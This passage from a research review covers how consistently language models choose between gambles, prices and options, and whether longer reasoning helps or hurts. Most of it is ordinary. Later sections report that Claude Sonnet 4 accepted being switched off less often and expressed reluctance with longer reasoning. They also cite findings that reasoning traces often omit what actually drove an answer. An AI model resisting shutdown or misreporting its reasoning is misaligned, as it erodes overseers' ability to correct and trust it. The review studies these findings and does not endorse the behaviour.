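Changing the reasoning setting also lengthened the average visible reply from 47 to 452 tokens, so writing out an explanation might have helped some models. That can't explain Gemini's improvement, because its visible replies stayed at about 50 tokens.

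The casino results provide a rough human comparison. Players chose the safer bet in 47 percent of the favourable pairs and priced it higher in 14 percent. The formulas give an inconsistency of 48 percent and a forced minimum of 33 percent for these pooled figures. Both are close to the models' scores at the lowest setting, but the bets were different, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

Because each player both chose between options and priced them, Lichtenstein and Slovic could also count how often a player's choice and prices disagreed, which was in 43 percent of cases. Separate calls to a model show that its choices and prices follow different patterns overall, but not how often it would contradict itself within one conversation.

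### What the forced minimum counts

The forced minimum can be above zero even when a model has no systematic inconsistency. With ten answers per question, a model that chose by coin flip and whose prices also varied at random would have an average forced minimum of roughly 16 percent, because its two shares would rarely match exactly. But chance should produce as many reversals in one direction as in the other. In the experiment, reversals in the human direction exceeded the opposite kind by 29.4 percentage points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest, an imbalance too large for sampling noise to plausibly explain.

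Tied prices are a more serious problem. Suppose a model calculates that two bets have the same expected value, prices them equally, and always chooses the safer one. Its p is 1 and its q is 0.5, so its inconsistency and its forced minimum are both 50 percent, all in the human direction. But someone who is indifferent between two bets can choose either without contradicting themselves. The experiment treated prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, and some of its pairs had nearly equal expected values. More reasoning could lead a model to price bets this way, so some of the inconsistency at the highest setting may not be real. Scoring tied pairs separately would show how much of it comes from ties.

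Noisy prices can also create a gap when the underlying preference is stable. Suppose a model prefers the safer bet and chooses it 95 percent of the time, but its prices vary so much that it prices the safer bet higher only 60 percent of the time. The forced minimum is 35 percent, although both methods favour the safer bet. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under basic assumptions about noise, one person's stable preference requires only that both shares fall on the same side of 50 percent. The earlier example, with shares of 80 and 35 percent, fails this test. Counting the bet pairs that fail it would give stronger evidence of reversals than averaging the forced minimum.

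O'Donoghue and colleagues also re-examined 323 human experiments that had compared choices with valuations. Even under their strongest assumptions about noise and differences between people, they could reject stable preferences in only 20 percent of the experiments. They had more statistical power with a second dataset that linked each person's choices to their valuations. In that dataset, they rejected stability in about 80 percent of 84 groups, but choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half. An experiment that collects a model's choice and prices in the same conversation could provide similarly linked data.

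### Why choices and prices might disagree

The experimenter's first explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning, while pricing draws attention to the payoff. Lichtenstein and Slovic had similarly proposed that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward too little. In their first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the riskier bets but 7 cents below it for the safer ones.

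A researcher could test this explanation by inferring a model's prices from its choices. This would mean offering a bet against a series of sure amounts and finding the amount at which the model chooses the bet half the time. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, did this with people. The usual reversals largely disappeared, but they returned when the same people stated prices more directly. If a model's reversals also disappeared, the pricing question would be the likely cause. If they remained, the model's choices would be intransitive, because it would be choosing the riskier bet over some sure amount, that amount over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the riskier one.

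Another test would be to ask what chance of winning would make one bet as good as the other, instead of asking for a price. If answering in dollars draws attention to payoffs, answering in percentages should draw it to the odds, and the usual reversal should shrink or change direction.

A second possibility is that the model has several ways of responding, each consistent on its own, much like the mixtures of rankings found in transitivity tests. The mix would probably have to differ between choosing and pricing, since the same mix would normally favour the safer bet about equally often in both. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* offers some evidence that models can switch methods. The study asked models to rate how they would feel about monetary outcomes. When they could use comparative ratings as reference points, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts.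 The study interprets this as a switch from learned associations between outcomes and feelings to local calculation.

If each way of responding is consistent, and the model keeps to one throughout a conversation, its choices and prices should agree within that conversation. But they might agree only because the model can read its earlier answer and match it. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave their students other work between the two tasks, but this wouldn't prevent matching in a model, because the earlier answer would still be in its context. A researcher could test for matching by inserting an earlier answer that the model didn't give. If the model's later answers matched the inserted one, agreement within a conversation would be weak evidence of a stable preference.

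The third explanation is that the models recognized a textbook problem and reproduced the usual human answers. Less familiar gambles would help test this. If reversals were common with the standard two-outcome bets but rare with unusual bets with the same tradeoff between probability and payoff, memory of the textbook pattern would be a likely cause. The experiment's results don't distinguish between the three explanations, and more than one could be true.

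### Selling for less than the buying price

People usually ask more to sell something they own than they would pay to buy it, a pattern called the endowment effect. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in language models. Their prompts described ordinary items such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one version, the model had just received the item and had to state the lowest price it would accept. In the other, it didn't own the item and had to state the highest price it would pay.

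With thinking on, Qwen3-4B's average selling price was $5.17 and its average buying price was $7.89. Every model tested had a higher buying price than selling price, including Llama 3.1, a chat model, so the effect doesn't depend on reasoning training.

Taken literally, these prices are easier to exploit than the human ones. Someone who would pay up to $5 for a mug and sell it for no less than $8 may miss some good trades but won't lose money by buying and reselling it. A model that would buy the mug for $7.89 and sell it for $5.17 could lose $2.72 each time a trader sold it the mug and bought it back.

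Tak and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B treated selling as a way to get rid of an unwanted item. They told the model either that it wanted to get rid of the item or that the item was a gift and someone else had asked to buy it. The average selling price was $3.84 in the first case and $4.13 in the second. This small difference fits the explanation, but both prices were below the original $5.17 and well below the buying price, so the desire to get rid of an item doesn't fully explain the gap between buying and selling prices.

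Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to quote a fair price instead of looking after their own interests. If so, the quoted price may not be the least the model would accept. Researchers could test this by asking it to choose between keeping the mug and receiving various sums of money. If it kept the mug when offered $6, its stated selling price would be a poor guide to its choices.

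### Prices and comparisons that fit no single utility

Companies may also ask models to judge what a customer would pay. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single utility function could account for such judgments. They gave six models short descriptions of a customer's priorities, then asked about flights, apartments and hotels. Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. Others presented two offers with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make them equally attractive.

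Suppose a model says that a customer would pay up to $300 for flight A and $400 for flight B, and the flights cost $220 and $360. The customer would come out $80 ahead with A and $40 ahead with B:

(400 − 360) − (300 − 220) = −40

Flight B would therefore have to be $40 cheaper to match A. If the model instead answers that B could cost $20 more, its two answers favour different flights.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and found the set of dollar values that best fit the average answers. For every model, they rejected the claim that one set of values could explain all the answers. The table gives the remaining error for hotels as a percentage of the average listed price. It also shows how many of 48 comparisons had a statistically detectable mismatch between the two types of question, and in how many the answers clearly favoured opposite offers.

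| Model | Reasoning setting | Hotel error | Mismatches | Opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | adaptive default | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | default | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | default, hidden reasoning | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | default | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none (chat model) | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | thinking off | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

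The two models that answered without thinking had the largest hotel errors. The gap was smaller for flights and apartments, where errors ranged from 1.6 to 6.1 percent. GPT-OSS did slightly worse than Qwen on apartments. Ford and colleagues didn't test the same model with and without thinking, so these results don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

The models rank differently by number of mismatches. Qwen had the fewest despite its large hotel error, possibly because its answers varied more, which makes it harder to show statistically that two averages differ. A model whose answers vary less can therefore have more detectable mismatches even if its average answers are closer together.

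The reasoning models had no clear advantage in another test. Ford and colleagues divided the difference between two offers into smaller steps, such as gradual increases in an apartment's floor area. The price changes for the steps should add up to the price change for the direct comparison. With 16 steps, the average discrepancy was 36.2 percent of the price for GPT-OSS, 17.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 10.5 percent for Llama, the lowest of the six models. The test used only four sequences, so the exact ranking of the models is not very reliable.

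The study assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at every price. A customer with a fixed budget might reasonably treat an extra $50 differently on a $100 hotel room than on a $1,000 one, which could account for some of the error. Some of the inconsistency may also arise because the models were estimating someone else's preferences from a description of only a sentence or two.

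## When longer reasoning makes choices less consistent

In the pricing experiment, models contradicted themselves less at their highest reasoning setting. Other researchers have found that long reasoning can do harm, which they usually call overthinking. The term can mean that a model wastes tokens, gives fewer correct answers, or makes less consistent choices. Most of the evidence concerns the first two.

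### Wasted tokens, wrong answers and inconsistent choices

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as extra thinking tokens that don't improve performance. It compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking helped with simple mathematics mainly in models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and it barely helped with questions that only required recalling a fact.

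Other studies report that accuracy eventually falls as reasoning gets longer. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), researchers made a model keep thinking when it would otherwise have stopped. Its accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as its thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens on average, then fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980 tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a later and smaller decline on difficult science questions. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter R1 model peaked at 55.6 percent with a budget of 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1 percent with 16,000. With 2,000 tokens, the model corrected wrong answers more than three times as often as it abandoned right ones, but with 16,000 it abandoned right answers almost three times as often as it corrected wrong ones.

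The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "overthinking" for both surplus reasoning and lost accuracy, but the two don't always go together. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly asked six open-weight models for an answer partway through their reasoning. Depending on the model, 41 to 74 percent of thinking tokens came after measured accuracy peaked, and accuracy then fell by 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points. Models with more surplus tokens did not necessarily lose more accuracy. Part of the measured loss may be an artefact, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the true peak.

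Neither problem implies inconsistent choices. A model that writes 10,000 tokens and picks the same option every time is wasteful but consistent. Accuracy can also fall while consistency rises. Suppose that after short reasoning a model picks the right one of two answers 80 percent of the time. Two attempts will then agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If longer reasoning leads it to the wrong answer 90 percent of the time, two attempts will agree 82 percent of the time. When a choice has no correct answer, accuracy can't fall.

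### Distraction and familiar puzzles

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to expose harm from long reasoning. In one, they told the model that someone had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The correct answer was always two. They compared different lengths of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for different amounts of thinking. In the natural version, they let the model decide how long to think, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by the length of the reasoning.

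Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent in its shortest answers to 30 percent in its longest. That decline did not appear in the controlled version. In their written reasoning, the models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. They sometimes considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractions.

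Another task imitated famous puzzles. In one question, there was a 50.7 percent chance that two people in a room shared a birthday, and models had to say how many rooms there were. They recognized the birthday paradox and attempted its usual complicated calculation. Accuracy tended to rise when distractions were added, most clearly for OpenAI's o3, apparently because the distractions made the puzzle harder to recognize. This is a kind of framing effect, since the models handled a trivial question differently when its wording resembled a famous one. It also adds to the doubts about testing models with textbook gambles.

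In a third task, the model predicted students' grades from their habits. This is closer to a choice based on preferences, because the model had to weigh several considerations. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor. With longer reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. A model comparing apartments has to weigh rent against floor area in much the same way, and if those weights depend on how long it reasons, its ranking will too. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected the problem, but a model choosing an apartment can't be shown such examples, because the choice has no correct answer.

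Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures, and accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests held up with longer reasoning. Only one clear result involved questions without a right answer. These questions asked whether the model would accept being switched off. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted fell from 60 to 47 percent as its reasoning got longer, while the share rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3 and stayed near 71 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Sonnet 4 tended to deny any wish to continue when it answered without reasoning, but with long reasoning it often expressed reluctance while questioning whether the feeling was real.

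Changing the thinking budget would therefore change the model's stated preference, which is a form of inconsistency. But the result doesn't show that Sonnet 4 contradicted itself more often at any one reasoning length. Gema and colleagues found flat or noisy trends on most of the other safety questions.

### More variable answers in longer attempts

A follow-up by some of the same researchers measured variation directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided a model's errors into two parts:

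error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is high when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and variance is high when its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question.

Variance made up more of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. But harder questions also take longer, so this comparison mixes length with difficulty. To separate the two, the researchers split the attempts at each question in a science set into a shorter and a longer half. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, though accuracy was similar in both.

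The similar accuracy matters because a model's error-incoherence can rise just because it answers correctly more often. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. In the squared-error version of the measure, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, so error-incoherence, which is variance divided by that sum, is p. A model that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.9 and one that is right 10 percent of the time scores 0.1, even though their answers vary equally often. A higher score could therefore mean only that the model has become more accurate, but when accuracy barely changes, it does point to more varied answers.

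Longer reasoning may still not cause the inconsistency. Suppose a model usually finds a simple argument and answers A after 500 tokens. Sometimes it doesn't find the argument, tries several approaches and ends up with A, B or C after 5,000 tokens. The longer attempts will give less consistent answers, but cutting them short would not make the answers agree.

Hägele and colleagues also requested longer reasoning by giving the models larger budgets. This raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps a model notice and correct its mistakes. Since requested and natural length had opposite effects in most models, much of the variation in naturally long attempts probably comes from whatever made those attempts long.

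These questions, like most in the study, had correct answers. The main exception was a set of open-ended questions about AI safety. The researchers used a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how widely the answers were spread. The spread was larger for questions that prompted longer reasoning, and Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every attempt. This variation is closer to inconsistency in preferences, but the result compares different questions, and two answers can differ in wording while expressing the same view.

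### How reasoning can drift between answers

Tak and colleagues published thinking traces that show how a simple choice can become unstable. They asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30 and told it to answer only "A", "B" or "Indifferent". The model wrote that $30 was more money, then that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money. It raised the possibility that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions or its awareness that it couldn't choose. After going back and forth several times, it concluded, "So I should respond with Indifferent," but then answered B, the $30.

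In another trace, the same model compared $100 today with $105 tomorrow. It calculated that at a realistic interest rate, $100 would grow to only $100.05 by the next day, so waiting was better. It then considered a rate of 5 percent a day, which it had already called unrealistic, cited the lack of a stated rate as a problem, and answered "Indifferent".

Each doubt in these traces is one that another attempt might not raise, or might raise at a different point. If the answer depends on which consideration comes last, it will vary between attempts. Suppose a model starts with $30 as its tentative answer and changes its mind with probability r each time it reconsiders. After n reconsiderations,

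P($30) = ½ + ½(1 − 2r)ⁿ

When r is 0.1, the model answers $30 in 90 percent of cases after one reconsideration, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten, so more reconsideration moves its answers closer to a 50/50 split.

The result is different if the model is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one. Suppose each reconsideration turns a wrong answer into the right one with probability 0.3 and a right answer into a wrong one with probability 0.02. After enough reconsideration, the model will be right about 94 percent of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.32), whichever answer it started with. A model can use arithmetic to check its choices between money gambles, but it may have no such check for other questions about what it prefers. Longer reasoning could therefore make its choices between gambles more consistent and its other choices less consistent.

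The traces illustrate this process but don't show how common it is. Tak and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' output, so they did not measure how much answers would vary between attempts. Despite traces like these, thinking raised compliance with the axioms overall.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found much less drift when four reasoning models decided whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The researchers kept the first part of a trace, had the model complete it several times and checked whether the decision changed. They scored variation from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even split between the two decisions. With the first 20 percent of the trace fixed, variation was below 0.2. For a single request, a score of 0.2 means about 95 percent of the continuations reach the same decision.

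Most of the later reasoning therefore had little effect on the decision. Some requests may have been too clear-cut to need much thought, as the paper acknowledges. The test also holds the first fifth of the trace fixed, so it would miss any differences between separate attempts that arise there.

A trace may not show what caused the answer, either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that traces usually did not mention hints that had changed a model's answer. The mismatch is more obvious in the $20-or-$30 trace, where the model chose B right after deciding on "Indifferent". Doubts that appear in a trace are therefore only possible causes of an inconsistent choice. To test whether a doubt affected the choice, a researcher could remove it from the trace, have the model continue from there and see whether the choice changes.

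### Emotion and deliberation

Tak and colleagues also found that thinking could strengthen the effect of emotion on choices. They induced emotions such as fear or anger in two ways. They either prompted the model to pretend to feel the emotion, or gave no instruction and added a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it wrote.

With thinking on and no induced emotion, Qwen3-4B usually gambled when the gamble had the higher expected value. When prompted to act even mildly afraid, it almost never gambled. When prompted to act angry, it gambled more, including when the sure amount was worth more. Changing the model's internal activity instead of the prompt had smaller effects, and its choices still depended on expected value.

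Emotions had weaker or less regular effects on several tasks when models answered without thinking. With thinking on, adding anger to a model's internal activity tended to make it assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment in legal cases. With thinking off, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. Sadness made models give away more money in a sharing game with thinking on, but had mixed effects with thinking off. The pattern did not hold on every task. For example, neither anger nor sadness reliably changed how much models relied on stereotypes.

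One moral question shows how a model can reason its way to a poor choice. Option A would save one life for certain. Option B had a 25 percent chance of saving five lives and a 75 percent chance of saving three. B would save at least three people, so even extreme caution gives no reason to choose A. When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B calculated that B would save 3.5 lives on average. It then wavered, reasoned that a frightened person would avoid uncertainty, and chose A. When told to act angry, it chose B.

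The model was partly following instructions, since the prompt had asked it to play a frightened person. That explanation doesn't apply when the researchers change the model's internal activity directly. Preferences that differ between emotional states needn't be inconsistent if the choices within each state fit together. The choices mostly did fit together, as compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under either method, though it fell further as the induced emotion grew stronger. The practical risk is that an emotional prompt could change which of the same options a model recommends.

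Much of this influence seems to come through the model's thinking. When Tak and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity only during thinking, its choices shifted in broadly the same way as when they altered it during both thinking and the final answer. This doesn't prove that the written arguments changed the choice, because the answer also draws on the altered internal activity from the thinking phase.

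### Asking for an explanation

Ge and colleagues found another possible case of too much reasoning in their study of gambles. They asked models for a letter alone, a letter with one brief sentence of explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Most chat models' choices were closest to expected value when asked for one sentence and further from it when asked for mathematics. But both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5's choices away from expected value.

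Four of the seven reasoning models were stable under all three instructions: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3 and the Qwen2.5 mathematics model. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the chat models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think chose the same way whether the prompt asked for no explanation or a brief one, but their choices changed considerably when it asked for mathematics.

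A model is inconsistent when it chooses differently because only the requested explanation has changed. Moving away from expected value isn't inconsistent in itself, since a cautious agent may do so on every question. Ge and colleagues score the effect of the requested explanation as they score order consistency, using the gap between a model's highest and lowest choice rates under the three instructions.

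Ge and colleagues suggest that asking a chat model for mathematics may make it write more without making it choose better. That doesn't explain why two reasoning models also shifted, or why the smaller Olmo model was stable when the larger one wasn't. The 1,024-token output limit could have contributed if it cut off more answers when the prompt asked for mathematics.

The prompts also asked for a choice "plus" an explanation. A chat model that followed this order would choose first, so its explanation couldn't influence the choice, although the request for mathematics still might. Buchanan and Foster had models reason before choosing, and position bias rose in all four small models they tested. That result shows more directly that reasoning can make choices less consistent, though it comes from prompted reasoning, not from models trained to reason.

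### A benchmark that blames overthinking

*Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and chat models on 17 measures from cognitive science, each scored from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.77 and GPT-4o averaged 0.68. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 0.74, compared with 0.68 for a Qwen chat model of the same size. But DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 0.75, slightly below its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 0.79. Zhou and colleagues say they have observed that reasoning models sometimes overthink.

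Three measures account for R1's lower score:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret aversion | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Self-reported preference for rational thinking | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Defeasible reasoning (revising a conclusion when new facts arrive) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Average of the other 14 measures | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The regret-aversion scores are all multiples of one-third, so that test may have had only three questions. If so, the largest difference comes from a single answer. The second measure is based on how the model describes its own thinking, not on its choices. Without these three measures, the two models score almost the same.

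The benchmark therefore gives little reason to think that R1 was less rational than V3, and even less to think that overthinking was the cause. Zhou and colleagues don't report how long the models reasoned on each question. To support their explanation, they would need to show that R1 made its mistakes after unusually long reasoning and that shortening the reasoning reduced those mistakes.

Most of these measures don't test consistency, either. Nearly nine-tenths of o1's advantage over GPT-4o came from three tests of logic, pattern-finding and causal reasoning, all of which have correct answers. A model can do better on them without ranking options more consistently.

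### Testing length on its own

To show that longer reasoning makes choices less consistent, an experiment has to keep the model's weights fixed, change only the length of reasoning, and measure whether the choices are consistent with each other. The table compares the main evidence against these three requirements.

| Evidence | Same weights | Only length changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
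| Gema and colleagues, requested budgets | Yes | Nearly (the request changes too) | Mostly accuracy |
| Hägele and colleagues, natural length | Yes | No (the model sets the length) | Variation, mostly on questions with right answers |
| Hägele and colleagues, requested budgets | Yes | Nearly | Variation, on questions with right answers |
| Tak and colleagues, induced emotion | Yes | No (thinking is on or off) | Shifts in choices and compliance with the axioms |
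| Ge and colleagues, explanations | Yes | No (the kind of explanation changes) | Consistency of choices |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | No | Mostly accuracy and self-description |

The studies that come closest to controlling reasoning length show little sign that longer reasoning generally makes choices less consistent. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced variation in most of the models Hägele and colleagues tested, and there were fewer contradictions at higher reasoning settings in the pricing experiment. Kraishan tested everyday decisions and found no reliable fall in bias as models used more thinking tokens. The clearest evidence that asking models to reason for longer does harm comes from Gema and colleagues' work on distraction, which mainly measured wrong answers.

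Researchers could test this more directly by asking a model to choose between apartments that differ in rent, size and location. They could cut off its thinking at set lengths, as *Entertain, then Cancel* did, and sample many traces at each length. They could check how often separate attempts agreed and whether the majority choices formed cycles. If longer reasoning helps a model apply a ranking it already has, attempts should agree more as length increases, and any cycles caused by noise should disappear. If the model keeps raising doubts it can't settle, agreement should fall towards 50 percent.
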